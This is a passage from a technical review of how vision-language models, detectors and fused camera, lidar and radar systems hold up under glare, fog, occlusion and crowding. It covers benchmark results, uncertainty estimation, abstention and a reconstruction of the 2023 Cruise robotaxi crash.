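Glare reduced accuracy much more on NuScenes-QA-mini, whose questions cover the number, type and state of objects around the car. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, and three other models lost between 5 and 8 points. Only DriveFusionQA-4B, a model trained on driving questions, improved, from 35.3% to 36.4%.

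Qwen's confidence didn't fall with its accuracy under glare. Mammen and colleagues report that the average gap between the two grew from 49.5 points on clean images to 63.4 with glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% with glare, so an operator couldn't have used it to recognise a bad image.

Small changes in accuracy can also be misleading. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 VLMs and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' predictions less reliable. Accuracy rose because some wrong answers became right.

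### When the answer comes from the question

A VLM can keep its score on a degraded image because it never needed the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this by replacing driving photographs with black images. The questions asked how an object was moving and gave three options, so guessing would score about 33%:

| Model | Real image | Black image |
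| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People scored 93.3% with the real images, while GPT-4o did no better with them than without them. Its stable score on foggy or blurred images is therefore not evidence of robust vision. Each question gave clues by including the camera's name and the object's coordinates, and a car straight ahead is usually moving forward. A low score on black images can be a good sign, because a model that doesn't guess gets no credit.

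Under Bayes' rule, prior expectations have more influence on the answer when the evidence is weaker. Suppose a user asks a driving model whether anything is blocking the lane, and past experience gives odds of 9 to 1 that the lane is clear. A sharp image of a pedestrian might be 90 times as likely if the lane is blocked as if it is clear, which changes the odds to 10 to 1 that it is blocked. In fog, the image might be only twice as likely if the lane is blocked. The odds are then 9 to 2 that the lane is clear, so the most probable answer is "clear", which misses the pedestrian.

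A VLM doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but its training rewards likely words, and a clear lane is usually the more likely description. Expectations can also cause false alarms, as when the models in Zhou's study treated an excavator as a sign of danger. Relying on expectations is reasonable when the view is poor, but it is risky because the answer reads just as fluently as one based on a clear image.

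The models could sometimes recognise bad images. When Xie and colleagues named the problem in the question, such as darkness, some models began to reply that they couldn't tell, which the test marks as wrong but a driver might prefer. GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images fell by 13 points. But recognising a problem didn't guarantee a better answer. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 identified the type of weather corruption in 69.7% of cases, yet LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" whatever the image contained.

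These models are from 2024 or earlier. Newer models seem to use the image for questions about specific objects, since glare lowered most of their scores in Mammen and colleagues' tests. Their scores on the driving theory questions stayed stable, but without a black-image control, this could reflect either robust vision or knowledge of the rules.

### A changed image and a changed verdict

Engineers sometimes measure robustness by how far a corruption moves the model's internal representation of an image. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, compared this movement with the change in a hazard score. The study used CLIP, a 2021 model that represents images and captions as lists of numbers in a shared space, so that a matching image and caption are close together. The score is

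Λ(x) = max f(x)·g(h) − max f(x)·g(n)

where f(x) represents the image, g(h) a hazard caption such as "a cyclist in the lane", and g(n) a safe caption such as "a clear lane ahead". A positive score means that the best hazard caption fits better than the best safe one.

If the best captions stay the same, the score changes only when the image's representation moves along the direction g(h) − g(n). A small move along this direction can change the result from "hazard" to "safe", while a much larger move at right angles to it has no effect.

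Richards applied seven corruptions at five severities to 2,000 road photographs. The correlation in the table compares how far the representation moved with how much the hazard score changed, and the other columns give the share of all images whose verdict changed:

| Corruption | Correlation | Hazard to safe | Safe to hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower resolution | 0.62 | 4.1% | 1.8% |
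| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Fog | 0.35 | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Occlusion | 0.27 | 2.5% | 15.3% |

Movement of the representation is therefore a poor guide to the effect of occlusion. The errors also differ in direction, since motion blur mostly removed hazard verdicts and covering part of the image mostly added them. Covering may add them because a masked road fits a caption such as "a clear road with no obstacles" less well, although Richards didn't test this.

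Richards compared each classification with CLIP's classification of the clean photograph rather than with a human label, so some changes may have corrected mistakes. Scenes with dense traffic, nearby road users or obvious obstructions also scored highest. The score may therefore partly measure how busy a road is, and blur could lower the score by making the traffic harder to see.

### Hiding a hazard by day and at night

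An occlusion's position can matter more than its size. In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) added a dark, blurred disc to driving footage to imitate dirt on the lens. The disc covered about a third of the image. In one version it hid a road user in the car's path, and in the other it sat at the same height on the far side of the image. They tested driving models, which plan the car's path directly from camera images, on the footage and checked whether the planned path would hit a road user.

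One model, AutoVLA, planned a path that led to a collision in 16.1% of 688 scenes with a clean view, 16.9% with the disc off to the side and 20.9% with the disc over the hazard. The loss of image quality alone therefore made little difference. In 92% of the scenes where a collision occurred only when the disc covered the hazard, the model planned to travel farther than it had with a clean view, as if the road were clear.

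Guo and Song repeated the comparison on real recordings made by day, in rain and at night. This makes it possible to check whether losses from occlusion and darkness add or multiply. The last column gives the extra collisions when the disc covered the hazard instead of the far side:

| Model | Setting | Scenes | Planned collisions, no disc | Extra with hazard hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
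| AutoVLA | Day | 842 | 15.7% | +4.8 points |
| AutoVLA | Rain | 186 | 35.5% | +2.2 points |
| AutoVLA | Night | 1,040 | 18.3% | +4.4 points |
| Qwen-Drive | Day | 817 | 3.5% | +1.7 points |
| Qwen-Drive | Rain | 179 | 1.1% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen-Drive | Night | 1,004 | 5.1% | +9.0 points |

If the effects of darkness and occlusion added, hiding the hazard would raise the collision rate by as many points at night as by day. If they multiplied, the increase would be proportional to the collision rate without the disc, giving 5.6 points at night for AutoVLA and 2.5 for Qwen-Drive. AutoVLA's actual increase at night was 4.4 points, too close to both predictions to tell which is right. Qwen-Drive's was 9.0 points, far above both, so for that model darkness and occlusion made each other's effects worse. This may be partly because Qwen-Drive responded less cautiously at night. When the disc hid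 the hazard, the model shortened its planned path by 1.06 metres by day but only 0.51 metres at night. The rain samples are too small to show a reliable change in collisions.

The day and night recordings show different scenes, so traffic, speed or distance could also contribute. The measured effect of simulated fog also depended on the choice of scenes. Fog raised Qwen-Drive's collision rate by 8.7 points in the first set of daytime and other recordings, but left it unchanged at 5.2% in a held-out set that mixed day, rain and night.

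The same method could separate the effects of crowding and bad weather. Researchers could add fog to the CrowdHuman photographs and repeat Chu and colleagues' comparison of crowded and uncrowded people. If the detector lost a larger share of its detections among crowded people, that would mean fog reduces detection more in crowds.

### Training on household hazards

A low score in a new setting can also mean that a model hasn't learned what the test's makers count as a hazard. In *TSHA*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of household hazards from real photographs, video frames and AI-generated images, with 64,961 question-and-answer pairs for training and 1,707 for testing. Of the 22 models they tested, InternVL2.5-26B did best without extra training, at 80.8%.

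The largest gain from training on the benchmark was 18.3 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose score rose from 64.2% to 82.5%. This is the average of a 26.2-point gain on questions with fixed options and a 10.4-point gain on open questions. GPT-4o marked the open answers. Human raters who marked the same two versions of the model on these answers found a gain of only 2.4 points. With the human marks, the overall gain would be 14.3 points.

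Much of the remaining gain may come from learning the benchmark's style or its rule for hazards. GPT-4o drafted the questions, right answers and wrong options for both training and testing, so a model could learn to recognise how the right options are worded. MiniCPM-4B reached 99.8% on the multiple-choice questions after training. Testing it without images would show how much of this score depends on them.

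Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that the rule for what counts as a hazard also affects accuracy. The model scored 78.3% on the open questions but only 33.9% when asked whether a room contained any hazard. Guessing would score 50% on a balanced set. A model can score that far below chance if it consistently disagrees with the annotators about what separates a hazard from ordinary clutter, although a problem with the answer format could have the same effect.

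The test set includes 400 videos from the video generator Sora and 307 generated panoramas, most of them intended to show several hazards at once. These can be used to test whether a model describes the main dangers in a busy generated scene, but not to measure how much extra hazards reduce accuracy, because Yu and colleagues give no scores by number of hazards and no matching scenes with just one hazard. Comparing the open and fixed-option scores doesn't isolate that effect either. All the open questions use the generated videos and panoramas, while 79% of the fixed-option images come from real scenes, so the format, the source and the number of hazards all change together.

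The panoramas may also be a weaker test than they seem. Yu and colleagues write that they reserved the panoramas for evaluation, but their figures also list 307 panoramas in the training data. If these are the same images, the trained models were tested on images used to train them.

### From synthetic to real scenes

Generated scenes let researchers test a system on a gas leak or a child near a fire without endangering anyone, and simulators let them change one thing at a time. The results are useful only if the system responds similarly to real scenes.

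Evidence is mixed on whether training on synthetic or edited images improves accuracy on real ones. Some of the gain from LabHazVision's synthetic laboratory images carried over to 21 real photographs, but the distance probe that Zhou trained on edited building-site images did little better than chance on unedited ones. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B separately on each of four image sources. AI-generated images raised its average score on five general tests by 1.1 points, and the other three sources raised it by 1.1 to 1.3 points. These tests weren't about safety, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on generated hazards helps a model find real ones.

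The severity setting of simulated weather also may not match its difficulty. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports the average distance between a driving model's planned path and the path the car actually took. This error was 0.69 metres on clean images, 0.79 metres in "easy" simulated rain and 0.75 metres in "hard" rain. The error was also larger in darkness at the "easy" setting than at the middle one.

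*Worsening Perception* (2021) compared a simulator with real road images by adding the same artificial water droplets to both. Detection accuracy fell at the same rate in both sets of images. This supports using the simulator's streets in place of real ones, but it doesn't show that artificial droplets behave like real rain. The only real droplets in the comparison were very light and had almost no effect on accuracy.

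*ObsDriveBench* (2026) tested transfer in the other direction, with a model trained on real bad weather. The model beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B in all 20 comparisons on artificially degraded driving images. On real recordings from another dataset, where it also used laser distance measurements, it was more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 0.93 points at night and 1.22 points in rain.

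## What can extra sensors, viewpoints and checks recover?

If a trolley hides a gas cylinder from a camera, the system needs another viewpoint to see it. A better camera in the same spot won't help, and neither will lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, because the trolley blocks the pulses too. Lidar can help when the cylinder is in plain view but too dark to make out in a photograph. A second model may make better use of the existing view, but it doesn't add a new one. A measure of the model's uncertainty can at most warn that something could be missing.

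### Early, middle and late fusion

Cameras record colour and texture but give distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance, and thermal cameras show differences in temperature. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes radar as largely immune to poor light and highly resilient to bad weather, although its reflections can produce "ghost" targets.

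A system can combine, or fuse, data from these sensors at three stages. Early fusion joins the raw data, for example by adding a lidar distance to each camera pixel. Middle fusion turns each sensor's data into a feature map and then merges the maps. Late fusion runs a separate model on each sensor's data and then combines the models' results.

With early or middle fusion, a faint outline in the camera image and a few lidar points can together reveal a worker, even if neither would be enough alone. But the system usually has to know which pixel matches which lidar point. Late fusion depends less on exact alignment and works better when a sensor fails, but each model may discard faint evidence before the system can combine it.

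Brenner, Reyes and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Pre-Logit Decoder Fusion for Five-Modality Segmentation with Unaligned T/UV Auxiliaries*. Their network labelled every pixel in scenes of fresh, plastic and decaying produce, using colour, depth, infrared, thermal and ultraviolet images. It merged the sensor data just before the final classification. A network that merged the data earlier was 1.34 points more accurate and about twice as fast, but it lost far more accuracy when a sensor failed.

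The late-merging network had a mean IoU of 84.2%, calculated on labelled regions instead of boxes. Removing the colour images lowered this by 59.5 points, removing the depth and infrared data by 49.6, removing the thermal images by 24.6, and removing the ultraviolet images by 16.8. These drops show how heavily the trained network depended on each sensor, but not how valuable the sensor is, because a network trained without thermal images, for example, might have learned to compensate.

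Shifting images by 20 pixels lowered performance by only 2.6 points, while removing a sensor lowered it by an average of 37.6. Training probably explains part of this tolerance, because the thermal and ultraviolet training images were already misaligned with the colour images.

### When two sensors miss the same hazard

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the same 1% of hazards (0.1 × 0.1). A system that accepts a report from either sensor therefore finds 99% of hazards, but it also accepts the false alarms of both.

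If each sensor misses a share p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation between misses | Hazards that both sensors miss |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

Fog correlates the sensors' misses even if those misses are independent in any given weather. Suppose each of two sensors misses 4% of hazards in clear air and 64% in fog, and a tenth of all hazards occur in fog. Each sensor then misses 10% of hazards overall. The share missed by both is 0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.64² = 4.2%, about four times the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. In fog, both sensors miss the same hazard 41% of the time.

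Occlusion limits the benefit of a second sensor even more. If 8% of hazards are completely behind something solid, a camera and a lidar mounted side by side both miss all of them, so the joint miss rate is 8% even if their other misses never coincide.

Separate software doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained networks to classify small images, varying the training data, architecture and starting weights. Even the most different networks had an error correlation close to 0.60. Giving the networks different two-dimensional views of the same three-dimensional digits reduced the correlation, but the combined system still performed worse than independent networks would. A special training method reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. These were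 toy tasks, so the correlation between the errors of a real camera and lidar could be quite different.

A small correlation matters more when failures are rare. Suppose a developer wants at most one joint miss per million cases. To show this directly with 95% confidence, the developer needs about three million independent test cases without a joint miss. If two subsystems fail independently, each can fail up to once in 1,000 cases, and the developer needs only about 3,700 failure-free cases for each, according to Gottschalk and colleagues' formula. But at that failure rate, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint misses 11 times as common as the target, and 0.6 makes them 600 times as common.

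In fog, a camera may miss an object while lidar reports a ghost, an object that isn't there, because of particles in the air. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses this example to suggest that the two sensors' errors could remain roughly independent if misses and ghosts are counted separately. However, *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists weaker signals and sparser lidar points, as well as false reflections, among the effects of fog, rain and snow, so lidar can miss objects in the same weather as a camera.

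Merging camera, radar and lidar into one channel also removes their independence, even though their coverage overlaps, as *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out. If the software needs all three, mud on the camera lens can disable it even when radar and lidar would be enough for a system designed to work without the camera.

### Fusion with a dirty lens or in snow

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, degraded one sensor at a time. BEVFusion is a middle-fusion detector that projects camera and lidar features onto a shared map of the scene from above. The team blurred parts of the camera images to imitate a dirty lens, or randomly removed 90% of the lidar points. The table gives AP averaged over the kinds of object:

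| Sensors used | Both clean | Camera soiled | 90% of lidar points removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera only | 35.6% | 20.9% | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7% | – | 34.1% |
| Camera and lidar | 68.5% | 65.7% | 50.1% |

The clean camera added 16 percentage points to the score with thinned lidar but only 3.8 with intact lidar, so it helped most when the lidar was poor. Damaging the lidar lowered the score more than damaging the camera did, but this doesn't prove that lidar is more fragile, because removing 90% of the lidar points and partly soiling a lens aren't equally severe. With 30% of the lidar points missing, the combined system still scored 67.3%. Kumar and colleagues always left one sensor clean, whereas real fog would degrade both.

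*RAF*, by Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), tests fusion in real weather. They added a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar and radar, then measured AP for cars seen from above. They grouped the recordings by whether the camera image was clear, partly obscured or completely obscured by snow, rain or fog:

| Detector | Clear image | Partly obscured | Completely obscured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
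| L4DR, lidar and radar | 77.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| L4DR with plain camera fusion | 81.5% | 77.5% | 55.6% |
| L4DR with a reliability map | 80.4% | 82.1% | 59.0% |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar | 68.8% | 73.0% | 38.8% |
| 3D-LRF with plain camera fusion | 69.8% | 68.8% | 25.4% |
| 3D-LRF with a reliability map | 72.2% | 74.5% | 38.4% |

With plain fusion, a useless camera image made both detectors perform worse than they did without a camera. The reliability map prevents this by giving each part of the image a value between 0 and 1 and weakening features with low values. To train the map, Park and colleagues labelled whole images as clean, mixed or noisy, and a network learned to compare camera features with lidar and radar features at the same location. Poor agreement marked a region as unreliable. When they trained the map only to improve detection, without these labels, it lowered L4DR's overall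 score from 78.6% to 76.4%.

A reliability map can keep a bad image from making the results worse, but it can't replace the information the image should have contained. When the camera was completely obscured, the best result was about the same as lidar and radar achieved without it. Lidar and radar together also scored lower in these recordings than in clear ones, by 18 points with L4DR and 30 with 3D-LRF. The recordings show different traffic, so the weather may not account for the whole drop, but the drop fits the concern that all the sensors get worse together.

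Good sensor fusion can also make a fault harder to notice. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods that compensate for a degraded sensor don't necessarily identify which sensor is faulty or why. Their toolkit adds 94 kinds of fault, including miscalibration and combined faults, to camera, lidar and radar recordings, and labels each affected frame. It could help developers test fault detection as well as accuracy.

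### Two cameras and a striped fence

A stereo system estimates distance from how far an object shifts sideways between the images from two nearby cameras. The distance is f × B / s, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and s is the shift in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.12 metres, a shift of 20 pixels means the object is 6 metres away.

Suppose the object is a fence with a stripe every 3 centimetres. At 6 metres, neighbouring stripes are 5 pixels apart in each image, and the correct shift between the two images is 20 pixels. If the software matches a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other, it measures a shift of 15 or 25 pixels and puts the fence at 8 or 4.8 metres.

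The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated patterns misled both traditional stereo software and AI models. In one test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Part of it then appeared close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, notes that such patterns also occur naturally, so the problem can arise without an attacker. The team developed changes to both kinds of software to handle them. Adding a second camera doesn't provide an independent check, because the repeated pattern disrupts the comparison between the two views.

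### Moving the camera or sharing a view

A moving robot can see around an obstacle, but it may have to travel a long way. If a cylinder is directly behind the middle of a trolley, the robot must move sideways by

h × D / (D − d)

to bring the centre of the cylinder into view, where h is half the trolley's width, d is the distance to the trolley and D is the distance to the cylinder. For a trolley 1 metre wide and 3 metres away, with the cylinder 1 metre behind it, the robot must move 2 metres. If the cylinder is only 25 centimetres behind the trolley, the robot must move 6.5 metres. Objects packed closely together are therefore the hardest to reveal by moving.

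In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a lidar-only detector failed to find a distant object with 90% of the lidar points missing. It found the object five samples later, after about 2.5 seconds, when the car had moved closer. The shorter distance helped more than the change in angle, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second would have covered 25 metres in that time. More views don't guarantee detection. The virtual robot in the earthquake-damaged workshop took about 40 images, yet GPT-4o still missed a cylinder behind another object.

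A fixed camera on the opposite wall avoids the wait. Two cameras miss only what is hidden from both, so the gain depends on how much their blind areas overlap. If each camera can't see 10% of the floor and the blind areas are unrelated, about 1% remains hidden. But a cylinder inside an open-topped crate is hidden from every camera at floor level, so a ceiling camera would help more than a third wall camera.

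A car can also receive detections from another vehicle or a roadside camera, which could warn it about a pedestrian its own sensors can't detect behind a parked van. But these detections are out of date by the time they arrive. A detected car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If its box is 4.5 metres long, that delay alone lowers the IoU between its old and new boxes to 0.5, the usual minimum for a match. The receiving car can correct for steady movement if the message includes a time and a speed, but not for a pedestrian who suddenly stops.

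Errors in the sender's estimate of its own position and heading have a similar effect. A 1-degree heading error shifts the reported position of an object 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres. A fusion system could then count one pedestrian twice or merge two into one. These errors matter less for a simple warning, because a driver can still slow down for a pedestrian whose reported position is off by a metre.

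Park and colleagues found that correcting misalignment between sensors on the same car can lower accuracy if the software searches too widely for a match. Their training software matched lidar or radar features to the image by searching a small window around the expected location. Widening the window from one cell to 5 × 5 cells raised L4DR's AP from 80.2% to 82.0%, but a 7 × 7 window lowered it to 79.4%. They attribute the drop to matches with the wrong part of the image. In a crowd, a wider search is more likely to reach a neighbouring person.

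### A detector that marks workers for a language model

Pointing to objects one at a time helped VLMs search and count. A separate detector can supply the locations instead. Adil, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification*. They used YOLOv11n to find workers and ten kinds of machinery, then added each object's name and position to a small VLM's prompt. The VLM also received the whole image and looked for four kinds of hazard, including missing protective equipment and a risk of falling.

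F1 rose for all six models tested. For Gemma-3 4B, the best of them, it rose from 34.5% to 50.6%, but recall fell:

| Gemma-3 4B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image only | 24.5% | 57.0% | 34.5% |
| Image and detected objects | 60.1% | 43.7% | 50.6% |

If these figures are totals over all hazards, the detector reduced false alarms from about 176 to 29 for every 100 real hazards, but increased misses from 43 to 56. That might help an inspector who has to investigate every alarm, but a site that relies on the system to find hazards would be worse off.

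Adil and colleagues suggest that the list of objects made the model focus on hazards near those objects. The detector has no class for exposed steel bars or loose wires, so the prompt doesn't mark them. The detector also found only 87.5% of the workers in its own test, and leaving a worker off the list could cause the VLM to miss that person. The results are also somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o drafted the reference answers and a single annotator corrected them.

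The VLM is much slower than the detector, which adds only 2.5 milliseconds per image. Gemma with the detector processed 0.42 images per second, or one every 2.4 seconds.

### A fast monitor and a slow one

Another design saves time by using a large model only in doubtful cases. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents HD-Guard, which monitors household robots on video. A fast model with 9 billion parameters rates each frame green, yellow or red. Red triggers an alarm at once. Yellow sends recent frames to a slower model with 30 billion parameters, while the fast one keeps monitoring.

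The benchmark has 438 videos, and all of them contain a hazard. A warning scores the full 100 points if it comes after the robot's movement towards the danger becomes visible and at least 0.2 seconds before the point of no return. The table compares HD-Guard with its fast model alone and with the best single model:

| System | Safety score | Warned too early | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast model alone (MiniCPM-o 4.5) | 17.8 | 45.0% | 29.7% |
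| HD-Guard | 24.9 | 24.9% | 32.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 28.4 | 53.9% | 8.7% |

HD-Guard improved on the fast model mainly by giving fewer premature warnings, but it missed slightly more hazards. InternVL3.5-8B missed far fewer and scored higher, but it warned too early in more than half of the videos. The test included no safe videos, so it cannot measure how often each system would stop a robot for no reason.

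The slow model can only correct cases that the fast one sends to it. Suppose the fast model rates 50% of hazards red, 30% yellow and 20% green. Even a perfect slow model would raise the share found only to 80%, because the green cases never reach it. In a crowded room, the fast model may overlook a small object and rate the scene green.

Pu and colleagues report an average delay of 3.1 seconds for HD-Guard, almost the same as for the fast model alone. That is still too long for many falls and collisions. To save time, HD-Guard gives the slow model only the last two frames, and in one case the slow model missed a hazard because the important evidence had appeared earlier.

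### Comparing a scene with past hazards

*Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models* (Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches 1,040 labelled building-site images for scenes similar to a new photograph and gives them to a VLM for comparison. The system then checks whether the conditions for a hazard are present, such as a worker near an edge without protection, and looks up the relevant safety rules only after confirming the hazard.

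On 260 test images, the full system had a precision of 0.939, a recall of 0.896 and an F1 of 0.917. The team reports that 6.1% of its output was hallucinated, substantially less than for the VLM alone. The similar images improved reliability the most. This approach addresses the weakness seen in Zhou's excavator test, where a familiar combination of objects was enough to trigger an alarm.

The high scores may depend on how closely the test images resemble the stored ones. The two sets total 1,300 images, split exactly 80 to 20. If they came from the same collection, the system might do worse at a new site. The search found usable examples in 89.8% of cases, which is close to the system's recall, as would be expected if the system mostly missed hazards that had no good match among the stored images. Unusual combinations of hazards are especially likely to have no match.

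### Confidence without a box

Operators need to know when to distrust a system's output. A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Calibration makes scores easier to interpret, but it applies only to boxes the detector returns.

Suppose a scene has 100 heavily hidden pedestrians. The detector returns 76 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.96, and 73 of them are right. Its scores are well calibrated, since 73 / 76 ≈ 0.96, but they don't show that it missed 27 people. The high average confidence could even reassure the operator, because the average excludes the hardest cases, which the detector missed.

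The miss rate in this example comes from *Occlusion for Free* (2026), in which Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues ran a YOLOv8 detector on street photographs. The detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. The team first tried to improve detection by adding estimated depth, covering parts of objects during training and changing the network's attention. None of the versions they tested helped outside the training data, so they developed a warning instead.

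The warning compares two estimates of distance from a single camera. One uses the height of the pedestrian's box, since a person farther away looks smaller. The other uses a depth model to find the nearest surface inside the box. The two agree for a fully visible pedestrian, and in one photograph they gave 10.5 and 10.7 metres. If a parked car covers the pedestrian's legs, the nearest surface belongs to the car. For a hidden pedestrian in the same photograph, the estimate was 20.8 metres from height but only 13.6 metres from depth.

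The score is the nearest depth in the box multiplied by the height of the box in pixels. A low value suggests occlusion. The score needs no labels for hidden people and no extra training, but it works only if the detector draws a box around the whole person, not just the visible part.

Among pedestrians that the detector found, the score correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of one heavily hidden and one fully visible pedestrian 90.9% of the time (an AUC of 0.909). Distance alone doesn't explain this, because the AUC was between 0.894 and 0.925 among pedestrians at similar distances. The AUC was lower for partly hidden pedestrians, at 0.775, and was 0.819 for occlusion in simulated streets.

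Onyenweaku and colleagues got an AUC of 0.888 when they included the pedestrians that the detector had missed. For these they used boxes drawn by people, which a robot wouldn't have. A robot can use the score to leave more room around a half-hidden pedestrian it has detected, but the score gives no warning about the 27% that the detector missed. For those, the robot would need to map the areas it can't see, such as the floor behind a trolley, and treat them as unknown instead of empty.

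### Doubt in a written answer

A VLM's answer has no bounding boxes, but software can still estimate how uncertain the answer is. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), by Huang, Wang and colleagues, describes three ways to do this. Software can use the probabilities of the words in the answer, but these tend to be too high. It can generate several answers and compare them, which takes more computing time. It can also prompt the model to rate its own confidence, but these ratings are often inaccurate.

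Their own method separates two sources of doubt. Conflict means that the model's internal signals both support and oppose the same answer, and ignorance means that there is little evidence. The method converts the weight of each piece of evidence, e, into a degree of belief, 1 − exp(−e). For a single candidate, conflict is the belief from supporting evidence multiplied by the belief from opposing evidence. Ignorance is the share of belief the opposing evidence leaves unassigned, exp(−e). Supporting and opposing weights of 2 and 1.5 give beliefs of 0.86 and 0.78, so conflict is 0.67 and ignorance is 0.22. With weights of 0.2 each, conflict is 0.03 and ignorance is 0.82.

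Huang and colleagues tested this on four open models. Conflict tended to be high when the models hallucinated, and ignorance tended to be high when the images were unfamiliar. Compared with strong existing methods, the conflict measure improved AUC for detecting bad outputs by a relative 10.4%, and the ignorance measure by a relative 7.5%. On a building site, high ignorance might be a reason to take a new photograph or send a human inspector, while high conflict might be a reason to look more closely at the same image.

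The method needs access to the model's internal signals, which users of most commercial models don't have. It also measures doubt only about the words the model writes. If a VLM lists the cable and the cylinder but leaves out the solvent, the solvent gets no doubt score. Asking the model about each kind of hazard separately would produce an answer to score, but only for the hazards asked about.

### Declining to answer

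A system with a useful measure of its uncertainty can abstain, or decline to answer, when the uncertainty is too high. Suppose a VLM judges 100 photographs and gets 80 right. If it abstains on the 20 with the highest uncertainty, and it would have got 12 of those wrong, it gets 72 of the remaining 80 right, or 90%. If its uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, it would have got only about four of the 20 wrong, and accuracy would stay at about 80%.

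The 20 photographs still need a decision, so a person has to check them or the work has to stop. If crowded scenes cause most of the uncertainty, the system will abstain most often where an inspector has the most to check. When a detector returns no box, the software that receives its output usually treats the space as empty, so returning no box is not the same as abstaining.

A robot can also keep several possible descriptions of a scene instead of choosing the most likely one. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tested this approach with software that assumed perception errors were independent, even though one disturbance caused several of them together. To reach the same target probability of including the correct description, the software kept up to 4.6 times as many descriptions as it would have needed if it had accounted for how the errors were related.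 This made the set less precise, but the probability the software assigned to it stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the true value, so the robot was not greatly overconfident.

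## What does this mean for use in unstructured real settings?

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. It belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the taxi's recordings, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy of the analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the separate timelines into one. The table counts seconds from the taxi's impact with the pedestrian:

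| Seconds | Events | What the taxi's software did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the taxi's lane against the signal | Tracks her, predicts that she will clear the lane, and speeds up from about 9 to 22 km/h |
| −4.8 | She is about to stop in the next lane, with a Nissan approaching | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but doesn't consider a collision between them |
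| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | Classifies her as human, then begins to lose track of her within a second |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | Speeds up slightly instead of braking, with only intermittent tracking |
| −0.25 | She lies directly ahead | Detects "occupied space" and commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | Chooses to pull over |
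| 1.83 to 8.8 | The taxi drags her at up to 12 km/h | Briefly detects her legs, but neither classifies nor tracks them |

### Two errors in the Cruise crash

The software detected both road users and predicted a path for each, but it didn't relate one road user to the other. In the same way, a system can detect a grinder and a can of solvent without recognising the fire risk they create together.

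The taxi's collision software later misjudged the woman's position. By the time of the impact, the taxi's own body hid most of her from the lidar sensors the software used. Only one raised leg was visible, bent towards the next lane, and the software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it. A side impact called for a milder response than a frontal one, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

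Exponent found that the wrong position contributed to the decision to pull over, but the intermittent classification didn't, because the collision software treats everything that isn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. A test that scored only whether the system labelled her correctly would therefore have missed the error that led to the dragging.

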